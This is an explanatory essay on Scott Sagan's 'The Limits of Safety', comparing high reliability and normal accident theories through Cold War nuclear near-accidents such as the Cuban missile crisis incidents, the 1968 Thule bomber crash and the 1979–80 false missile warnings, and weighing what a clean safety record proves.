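# Scott Sagan's "The Limits of Safety" and its lessons for AI risk

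## The book's question and the two theories it tests

*The Limits of Safety* is a 1993 book by the American political scientist Scott Sagan on the risk of accidental nuclear war. No accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war. By the early 1990s, many scholars and officials took that as grounds for trusting nuclear arsenals to stay safe. Princeton University Press, which published the book, describes an "apparently excellent safety record". Sagan used formerly classified US archives to investigate whether catastrophe had been avoided because the organizations in charge were good at their work or for some less reassuring reason. He had a little inside experience of these organizations, as Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a year, 1984–85, in the nuclear and chemical division of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Researchers who worry about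 accidents with advanced AI have since borrowed from the book and, more often, from the two bodies of theory behind it.

High reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-led organizations can run hazardous technology with almost no serious failures. Normal accident theory, developed by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) treat these as the two prominent sociological schools on organizational safety. They became rivals largely through Sagan, who was the first to suggest that they contradicted each other on crucial points, according to the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011). Sagan also introduced the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" for the two theories.

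### High reliability theory

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that did dangerous work every day and had surprisingly few accidents. Its founders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. The organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They started with the federal air traffic control system, the electric operations and power generation departments of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and peacetime flight operations on the Navy's nuclear carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. Later they added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. As Bourrier stresses, the group chose these cases because their records were already outstanding, and it never intended them to be a representative sample.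 Much of the research was fieldwork, in which the group interviewed people and watched ordinary operations, whereas most accident researchers start with an accident and work backwards.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, placed flight operations on aircraft carriers closest to the "edge of the envelope" of everything the group studied, with the least stable environment and the sharpest tension between safety and efficiency. Yet carriers have become far less dangerous. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts are not adjusted for changes in the fleet or the aircraft, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from better organization. Still, a hundredfold drop is hard to reconcile with the view that trying harder achieves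 little.

At the start of their carrier article, which the *Naval War College Review* reprinted as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), the Berkeley researchers accepted that the pessimists' idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in both experience and theory, but they were interested in the exceptions.

Sagan stated the optimists' assumption in a form they could defend. They hold that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (Sagan's words, quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*), even if people do not behave rationally. A tired or careless person makes mistakes, but a second person can catch them, drills can make them rarer, and a budget can pay for both. Sagan drew four conditions for very safe operation from the optimists' literature.

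Leaders must put safety first. Backups and training cost money and slow the work down, and only people at the top can decide to accept both year after year. Subordinates also watch what their superiors reward, so leaders have to make that priority clear and consistent.

The organization also needs redundancy, meaning duplicate or overlapping parts, people or checks, so that one works when another fails. Redundancy can make a very reliable system out of less reliable parts. If two alarms each fail once in 100 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one emergency in 10,000.

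Under the third condition, the person nearest a problem must have the authority to act without waiting for orders. That would be reckless if everyone improvised differently, so the condition also requires a strong culture that gives people the same priorities and reflexes, and constant operation and training to keep those reflexes fresh. The carriers were the best example. Rochlin and colleagues noted "with some surprise" how flexible a carrier was in daily work, because it has a steep formal hierarchy and the team had supposed that officers ran it by the book. La Porte and Paula Consolini generalized this in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. They argued that rank and procedure govern in quiet periods. When the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank, and in an emergency people switch to roles they have rehearsed.

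Finally, the organization must learn by trial and error and, where errors would be too dangerous, by simulation and by imagining failures in advance. Sagan's "high reliability theory" somewhat blends different views on this point. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky emphasized trial and error, but Bourrier reports that the Berkeley group was reluctant to follow him because some of the organizations it studied, such as air traffic control, could not risk the errors.

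### Normal accident theory

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves on their lines were still closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the command to shut, and the operators took this to mean that it had shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve while another instrument made the system appear to have too much water. The operators cut back the emergency supply, as their training told them to, and more than half the core melted.

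In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone, but the combination, which the designers had not imagined, defeated them. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived finally saw what they were missing.

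In *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999), Perrow used the term interactive complexity to mean that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. He attributed this property to the system rather than to any part or person, and it need not involve advanced technology. One of his examples is an accident on an oil tanker whose cargo affected its engines because the two were close together, not because anyone had designed a connection. The tanker scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

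Tight coupling, a separate property, means that one failure spreads quickly, with little slack or time to step in. The process cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and any buffers must be built in from the start because no one can improvise them later. Perrow gives a dam as an example of a system that is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, everyone understands what is happening, even if they can't stop it. His example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. Only systems with both properties have normal accidents. Because they are complex, small failures will eventually combine in a way that the staff cannot understand for a critical period, and because they are tightly coupled, the failure spreads before the staff can work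 out what is happening.

An accident can be "normal" in Perrow's sense and still be rare. He compares it to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. He also applies the label narrowly, excluding Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. And he thinks some dangerous systems can be made safer. Air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's main examples, became safer as new rules and narrow routes loosened its coupling, so its good record is consistent with his theory.

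Perrow sees two reasons why better management will not make a system safe if it stays complex and tightly coupled. The first is that safeguards can fail together. The calculation for the two alarms assumes that they fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a common power supply, knocks out both once in 1,000 emergencies, the pair fails about eleven times as often as calculated. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that these "common-mode failures" came from adding complexity to designs, often complexity that engineers had added to prevent them.

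The other reason is a dilemma about authority. A tightly coupled system needs central control because events move fast, the response must follow a fixed sequence, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. A complex system needs local discretion because only the operators on the spot have a chance of working out what an odd combination of small failures means. Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organization to be both centralized and decentralized at the same time. La Porte and Consolini's shifting patterns of authority are the optimists' most direct reply. This reply works as long as people can tell whether a situation demands central or local control, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not. Where the possible catastrophe is large enough, Perrow thinks society should abandon the system, cut it back sharply, or redesign it to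 be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### What Sagan added to Perrow

In the kind of accident central to Perrow's theory, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Sagan thought the theory left out too much of how organizations behave. According to Perrow, Sagan expanded it in two directions, the limits of rationality and the role of group interests.

The first of these comes from the "garbage can" model of James March and other organization theorists. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides on the book's opening chapter, lists the model's features: organizations pursue inconsistent goals, use technology they do not fully understand, and make decisions with changing participants. The optimists, by contrast, see an organization as close to a single rational actor, with stable aims and well insulated from outside pressures.

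Sagan's argument relies more on group interests. A nuclear command is made up of units with their own budgets, careers and missions, and safety competes with all of these. It competes even with the mission because whatever makes a weapon quick to use on purpose tends to make it easier to use by mistake. Borrie (2014) reports in *A Limit to Safety* that in the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices that scientists at the Sandia weapons laboratory wanted to install in warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Sagan later wrote in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, that some Air Force officers and civilians feared a loss of military readiness. They need not have been careless about accidents, since they had other interests to protect as well.

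Interests also get in the way of learning, which the optimists' theory needs most. The simplest obstacle is blame. If an investigation can blame an accident on an operator, the fix is a better operator and nobody has to pay for a redesign. Operators know this and report less. *Normal Accidents* describes an example from aviation. In the late 1960s the US aviation regulator sponsored a supposedly punishment-free scheme for reporting hazards, but pilots and controllers would not support it. A new scheme in 1975, run by NASA and guaranteeing immunity in all but extreme cases, brought in more than 4,000 reports a year. Blame does suppress information, but a well-designed institution can recover some of it.

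Secrecy does similar damage, because a unit that classifies its mishaps keeps them from neighbouring units that could use the warning and from outsiders who might dispute the official story. Even honest and open investigators face ambiguous evidence. When a near-accident ends harmlessly, one officer can conclude that the safeguards worked and another that they nearly failed, and the organization tends to record the interpretation that suits it. Near the end of the book, Sagan wrote that "the problems identified in this book were not the product of incompetent organizations," a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

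Sagan set out the disagreement in a table, which Borrie reproduces. Condensed to the four conditions, it runs as follows.

| Condition | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory, with Sagan's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | Safety is the organization's priority | Safety is one of several competing goals |
| Redundancy | Duplication and overlap make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Duplication adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
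| Local authority, culture and training | People on the spot respond quickly and in the same way, and practice keeps them sharp | Tight coupling needs central control; military-style discipline conflicts with democratic values; no one can train for the unimagined or the politically unpalatable |
| Learning | Trial and error works, with help from simulation | Denial of responsibility, faulty reports and rewritten history cripple it |

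### Why nuclear weapons were a hard test

A theory gains the most support when its predictions hold in a case where they seemed likely to fail. Sagan argued that US nuclear command was such a case for the pessimists' theory, because it met the optimists' conditions for safety about as well as any real organization is likely to.

American leaders gave very high priority to preventing an accidental war, partly because no one in Washington could expect to escape a nuclear exchange, whereas the managers of a chemical company can live far from the plant. Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force command that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, had money for backups, maintenance and constant exercises on a scale that no civilian industry could match. It also had military discipline, with people who lived apart from civilian society, trained intensely and obeyed orders.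 Perrow had objected that a democracy could not impose such a regime on the staff of an ordinary power plant, but the Air Force already had one. There had also been no accidental war in nearly five decades.

The systems themselves, though, were of the kind Perrow worried about. His chart of technologies groups nuclear weapons accidents with nuclear power plants, as complex and tightly coupled. This made the case a hard test of the pessimists' view of organizations, but a rather easier one of Perrow's view of structure. If serious problems appeared even here, operators with smaller budgets and looser discipline would have little reason to feel safe. Finding none would weaken normal accident theory less than it might seem to, because a long period without accidents can be consistent with a theory of rare events.

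Because there had been no accidental war to explain, Sagan looked for points where the two theories made opposite predictions. He worked out where and when Perrow's theory predicted trouble, then searched the archives there for near-accidents, events that stopped short of catastrophe but could plausibly have led to one. He saw a problem with this method, which the Portuguese slides call a catch-22. The more near-accidents a pessimist finds, the more often an optimist can answer that the system caught the problem in time. Counting near-accidents could not show which theory was right, so Sagan had to find out what had stopped the sequence of events in each case and whether anyone had planned for it to stop there.

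## What Sagan found in the nuclear record

Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland, and false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980.

### The Cuban missile crisis

During the crisis, most US forces went to DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, on a readiness scale that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. A higher alert makes bombers and missiles harder to destroy on the ground. It also means that tired people whose routines have just changed are handling more live weapons, and Perrow's theory predicts accidents under those conditions. In *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, the physician Alan Phillips traces several of the crisis's dangerous incidents to changes meant to improve readiness. He adopts Sagan's version wherever accounts disagree.

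At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews were fitting nuclear warheads to intercontinental missiles. One missile was already due for a test flight and kept its test nose cone. Sagan identifies it as an Atlas, though Phillips calls it a Titan. The base launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962. Sagan notes that Washington had given no further orders and that senior leaders did not know about the launch, even though they were carefully following the Soviet missiles in Cuba (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons*, 2010). A Soviet observer might have known that the base was arming its missiles without knowing that this one was a test. No safeguard stopped the sequence, but Moscow had no early-warning satellites, so it was poorly placed to see the launch and mistake it for an attack. The test programme and the alert each made sense alone. The danger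 came from running both at one base, which is an example of interactive complexity.

That afternoon, a Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida worried the radar crew at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they could plot its course. The order to notify radar stations of test launches in advance came only after this incident.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had started, because they knew there would be no practice drills at DEFCON 3. That rule was a sensible way to prevent confusion, but here it made the false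 alarm more convincing. The aircraft were already starting down the runway when the base contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, so someone raced out in a car and signalled them to stop. Optimists can fairly credit the people at Volk Field, who did what the theory says people on the spot should do. But nobody had planned to stop the aircraft with a car, and the danger began with a safeguard, the security alarm.

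On the night of 26–27 October, a U-2 spy plane left Alaska to collect radioactive traces of Soviet nuclear tests. It was flying a new route over the North Pole, where the pilot could check his position only by sextant. The aurora spoiled his readings and he strayed over Siberia. U-2 pilots had orders to stay 100 miles from Soviet airspace, but they could follow those orders only if they knew where they were. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles went up to escort him home. For a short while, any one of the American fighter pilots could have decided to use a nuclear weapon without approval from Washington. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided back towards Alaska, and the two sets of fighters never met.

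The Air Force had an earlier warning about navigation in the Arctic. On 23 August, a nuclear-armed B-52 crew flew 20 degrees off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Commanders responded by choosing a less provocative route, but the orders had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the radar operators at Moorestown wrongly told NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Two backups should have caught the error, but the overlapping radars were not operating, and the facility that normally told radar crews about passing satellites had been busy with other work for the crisis. NORAD alerted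 its whole force, and 9:02 passed without an explosion. Some retellings put the radar in Alabama, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which cites Sagan's pages on the incident, also places it at Moorestown.

That evening, operators at a newly opened radar in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, so it trusted the report more than it would have trusted one from a new station. Moorestown did not correct the mistake. Once more, no missiles landed. Waiting for impact is a reliable way to check a warning, but it requires commanders who are willing to wait.

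Subordinates did not always act on their leaders' priorities. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, agreed to keep NATO off alert so as not to provoke Moscow. Several of Norstad's subordinates raised the readiness of their bases anyway. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service without the normal safety checks, and for a time the safeguards against an unauthorized launch were weaker than their designers had intended. According to Phillips, no combination of errors there threatened such a launch. The episode is still a problem for the claim that a well-led organization puts safety first, because the Air Force put readiness ahead of safety when a mistake would have done the most harm.

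### The Thule bomber crash

Sagan gave a chapter, "Redundancy and Reliability", to a single accident at Thule in Greenland, the site of one of the big radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The Soviet Union would have had good reason to destroy the radar at the start of a war, so if Thule suddenly went silent, Strategic Air Command needed to know whether it had been attacked or a line had merely broken.

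On 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha lost its lines to NORAD and to the Thule radar at the same moment. The command believed that it had several independent routes, and it seemed very unlikely that they would all fail at once by chance, so it ordered bomber crews across the country to prepare for take-off. Every route ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were redundant. The alarm was resolved when the crew of a B-52 circling near Thule radioed the base and reported that nothing had happened.

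By 1968 there were three ways to check on the base at Thule: a direct radio link, a "bomb alarm", and a B-52 that flew nearby and could relay messages. The bomb alarm was a sensor whose signal at the command posts was normally green, turned yellow if the sensor lost contact, and turned red at the flash of a nuclear explosion. If the radio link failed but the bomber's crew reported that the base was quiet, the fault lay in the link, and if the crew went silent while the base stayed in contact, something had happened to the bomber.

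But the three checks were not independent, because the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. It was on airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes how the accident began. On 21 January 1968 the crew brought extra seat cushions aboard and put them too close to a heat source. Hours into the flight, something began to smoke. The crew used up their fire extinguishers, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the crew had to bail out first, with no time to contact headquarters. Six of the seven survived. The empty bomber flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

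Designers try to make a bomb "one-point safe", meaning that there is no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. Phillips reports that nobody could guarantee this for the weapons of the time. A nuclear explosion near the base would have cut the radio link, destroyed the bomber and turned the bomb alarm red. Commanders would have seen the pattern they expected from a Soviet strike on Thule, with three sources apparently in agreement. This would have been a common-mode failure caused by one of the backups.

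The bomb alarm was also less dependable than it looked. During the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, the alarms in the affected area should have turned yellow, but two of them, in different cities, turned red because of circuit errors. The federal Office of Emergency Planning then went on full alert.

Officials in Washington could have thought of the innocent explanation only if they had known that a bomber was flying near Thule. The map of alert routes that the president had approved showed no such flight. Phillips writes that the route had apparently changed without anyone informing the White House.

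The base survived, and nobody mistook the crash for an attack. The bombs' designers deserve some of the credit, because they had worked to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash. But no one was steering the aircraft, so it missed the base by luck. Sagan later used the term "the problem of redundancy problem" in The American Scholar for the way backups can add danger.

In the 1961 outage, though, the B-52 did exactly what it was there to do. Whether the flights made a mistaken war less likely overall depends on how often the lines failed and how often a bomber might crash near the base, and one case of each is too few to tell. Crashes were certainly not freak events, since Thule was the fifth loss of a nuclear-armed B-52 on such missions in seven years, by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) calls Thule the "final straw". The Air Force did learn from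 the crashes, but only after the fifth, when it ended airborne alert the next day.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Sagan called the next chapter "Learning by Trial and Terror". By 1979 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch and radars that tracked missiles in flight. NORAD's computers in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command, to the Pentagon's command centre and to an alternate centre in Maryland. Ambiguous signals were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate by Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America.

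On the morning of 9 November 1979, the screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Crews in the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false alarm occurred when a simulated attack, run to test NORAD's computers, somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Staff had seen the risk and asked for a separate computer for testing, but were turned down for lack of funds.

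Some of the explanations that followed were unreliable. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan pointed out that there had been none. NORAD's briefers told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, which says NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the incident. He added that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repetition.

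At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, though NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack, but with different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference of senior officers, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference itself set off further alert measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

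The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages. As at Thule, a device for checking the warning system could itself cause false warnings.

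Officers recognized the June warnings as false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The independent sensors were a good design feature and had also ended the November alarm. The other two clues came from the way this chip happened to fail, whereas the simulated attack in November had looked realistic.

Officials had learned some lessons by June. NORAD launched no fighters, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Strategic Air Command reacted much as before. It waited until after the June alarms to tell its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The separate test computers that NORAD had wanted before November began operating in September 1980, as part of a $16 million facility.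 Approvals that usually took 12 to 18 months had gone through in less than two, so officials could find money and act quickly once the need was embarrassing enough. But the facility would not have helped with a faulty chip. Forden makes the general point in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that officials fixed the specific problem each time and then met a new one.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), thought the trouble had deeper causes. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO blamed years of delay on fragmented management and on a decision to make NORAD use standard military computers that were inadequate for its work. GAO noted elsewhere that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false events but that the events had continued.

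Official bodies disagreed about how serious the alarms had been. The GAO wrote that they "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater thought that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had caught the machine's error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown likewise told President Carter to expect more false alerts and to rely on "human safeguards".

Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the design of the command system was at fault. He also thought that a false alert could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A coincidence with a test was plausible. On 15 March 1980, the day after Hartinger's letter, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be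 heading for the United States. Senior officers held a conference about that launch as well. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would also have shown real missiles in the air.

### Sagan's conclusions and recommendations

In the last chapter, Sagan judged normal accident theory, with his additions about competing interests, the better guide to his findings. He thought the United States had avoided accidental war more through individual common sense, Soviet restraint and a good deal of luck than through safeguards working as planned. He also feared that one mistaken nuclear strike would have led to further mistakes in the confusion that followed.

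Sagan recommended modernizing the arsenal with safer weapons and having outsiders review nuclear safety. More backups would not be enough, since backups had caused some of the trouble. He also wanted an active effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, because new nuclear states would have the same organizational problems and many would have less money for safeguards.

The most direct remedy for tight coupling was to keep fewer weapons ready for immediate use, which would give people more time to discover that a warning was false. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off high alert in 1991, two years before the book came out, and moved their weapons into storage. The land-based missiles stayed on alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists was still campaigning against this in 2015.

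## Whether the record shows safety or luck

Sagan attributed much of the escape from accidental war to luck, while officials such as Harold Brown credited human safeguards. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues praise Sagan's "masterful collection of horrendous near-misses" but think a reader could interpret it as showing either luck or a well-defended system.

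### What an averted accident proves

The yearly chance of a catastrophe is roughly the number of dangerous sequences that begin in a year times the chance that each one ends in catastrophe. Sagan's archival research showed that such sequences began more often than outsiders had believed. The optimists' reply concerns the chance that a sequence ends in catastrophe. A hundred false alarms have a 63% chance of causing war if each has a 1 in 100 chance, but only a 0.1% chance if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

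Sagan tried to judge that chance by asking what had stopped each sequence, and the answers were mixed. In June 1980 it was independent sensors, a planned defence. At Thule in 1968 it was partly where an empty aircraft happened to come down. Optimists can fairly say that quick thinking is not luck, because good organizations train people for it. But if planned checks and improvisation both count as the system working, almost nothing short of a war could count against the optimists' view. The pessimists' view is just as hard to test if they attribute every escape to luck.

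The chemical industry offers a larger sample. In 1984 a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 4,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, none of which became a catastrophe. Perrow attributes the difference largely to circumstances such as the wind, the time of day and how many people were nearby. Few workers were at the Flixborough chemical plant in England when it exploded in 1974, because it was a Saturday. An industry can therefore have many dangerous failures and few catastrophes without its managers deserving the credit. But 17 releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how close each one came. That outcome would be almost certain if each release had one chance in 1,000 of becoming a catastrophe, and it would still happen 42% of the time if the chance were one in 20.

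The outcome also influences expert judgement. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it had a leak like Bhopal's but smaller, and the inspectors returned and decided that the plant had been an accident waiting to happen.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a war is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, so the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above that level. When Sagan's book came out, after 48 years, the limit was about 6%. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of a clean record so far would be 44%, and the chance of a war in the next hundred years would be 63%. At 0.1% a year, the chance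 of a clean record so far would be 92%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk.

The risk of war was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year. If the risk varies like this, the record limits only the total over the whole period, so it is consistent with a one-in-three chance of war in 1962 alone.

A clean record means more when there have been many trials. Roberts, of the Berkeley group, proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that nearly any organization passes this test, because one can imagine a failure at every second. They want to use accident rates for a particular activity instead, and by that measure carrier landings do worse than many other hazardous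 activities. Carriers land enough aircraft for someone to calculate a rate, but there have been only a handful of nuclear crises.

Survivorship bias also weakens the record as evidence. A large nuclear war would have killed many of the people who might now study the record, so anyone able to study it was likely to find no such war. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a record every observer was bound to see is no evidence at all. Others argue that it is still evidence of low risk, because observers were more likely to survive if the risk was low. The problem is much smaller for a single accidental explosion, which most people would have survived. So the absence of an accidental explosion is stronger evidence about the design of the bombs than the absence of an accidental war is about the command system.

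Historians have probably missed some near-accidents. Sagan suspected that he had found only a small share of them, because the archival work was so difficult. The United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, and other nuclear states are less open. Most of the known cases are American or Soviet, and it would be surprising if the other nuclear states had had almost none. But a longer list would not necessarily mean a higher risk. If there were twice as many near-accidents and still no war, each was on average less likely to cause one. The hidden cases would raise estimates of the risk mainly if some of them came closer to war than the known ones.

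### Whether the theories compete

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published responses to Sagan's book from both sides. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte denied that the Berkeley group's work competed with Perrow's and said it could be regarded as a follow-up. Perrow called Sagan's book an "enhancement" of a theory of accidents, but he did not accept that the Berkeley theory came from his own. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, thinks Sagan probably did not invent the quarrel. The group had already argued with Perrow in its early papers, and in 1988 Roberts had complained that Perrow looked at organizations like an engineer.

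La Porte was right that the central claims can both be true. It may be impossible to rule out accidents forever, but some organizations may still make them very rare. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) describes this reading, in which Perrow's conditions are real but normal accidents happen less often than his theory suggests, and the Berkeley research helps to explain why.

The theories do conflict on practical questions, such as whether another backup makes a system safer. Leveson and colleagues think the two sides had different systems in mind. A backup protects a loosely coupled system against random breakdowns, but it does not protect a complex, tightly coupled system against a design mistake and may make the design harder to understand. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, likewise found that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes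 lead to similar conclusions about the same case.

The two sides also attacked each other's methods. Perrow suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the organizations they studied to judge them objectively. Three senior researchers had followed two carriers for three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. They spread themselves around the ship to reduce individual bias, but they depended on the Navy's trust for access, and Bourrier concedes that the group never fully explained its methods. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents that other people had written after the event, and Sagan had shown how far such documents can suit the interests of the units that write them.

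Both sides chose their cases in ways that weaken their evidence. The Berkeley group studied organizations with excellent records, which cannot show that the practices it saw there caused the records. Sagan looked for trouble where Perrow's theory predicted it, but did not make a matching search where the theory predicted little trouble. Perrow makes a similar criticism of accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, though nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and no accident.

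The carriers may not have been a test of Perrow's theory. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the people in their organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Dulac and colleagues reply that such knowledge rules out interactive complexity by definition. They also consider the carriers loosely coupled, because in peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. They argue that the good records of these simpler systems support Perrow.

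Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can stop a landing, which La Porte and Consolini cited as an example of local authority. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only abort landings, which is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic around the ship. An officer looking at a missile warning has no comparably safe option, since waiting is safe if the warning is false but may be disastrous if it is real.

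Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, complains that the debate has persisted without progress. But it did produce good case studies. Haavik and colleagues mention Sagan's own research and Scott Snook's book on how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq.

### Whether normal accident theory can be tested

Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement, and he admitted in a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that this might be circular, because he may have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If air traffic control has few accidents, an analyst may decide that it "must" be simpler or more loosely coupled than it looks, and then search for evidence of that. Perrow thought a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and a set of systems he had not already used.

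Sagan's book partly answers this worry. Perrow had put nuclear weapons and early warning in the dangerous corner of the chart years before Sagan searched the archives, so Perrow could not have based the placement on Sagan's findings.

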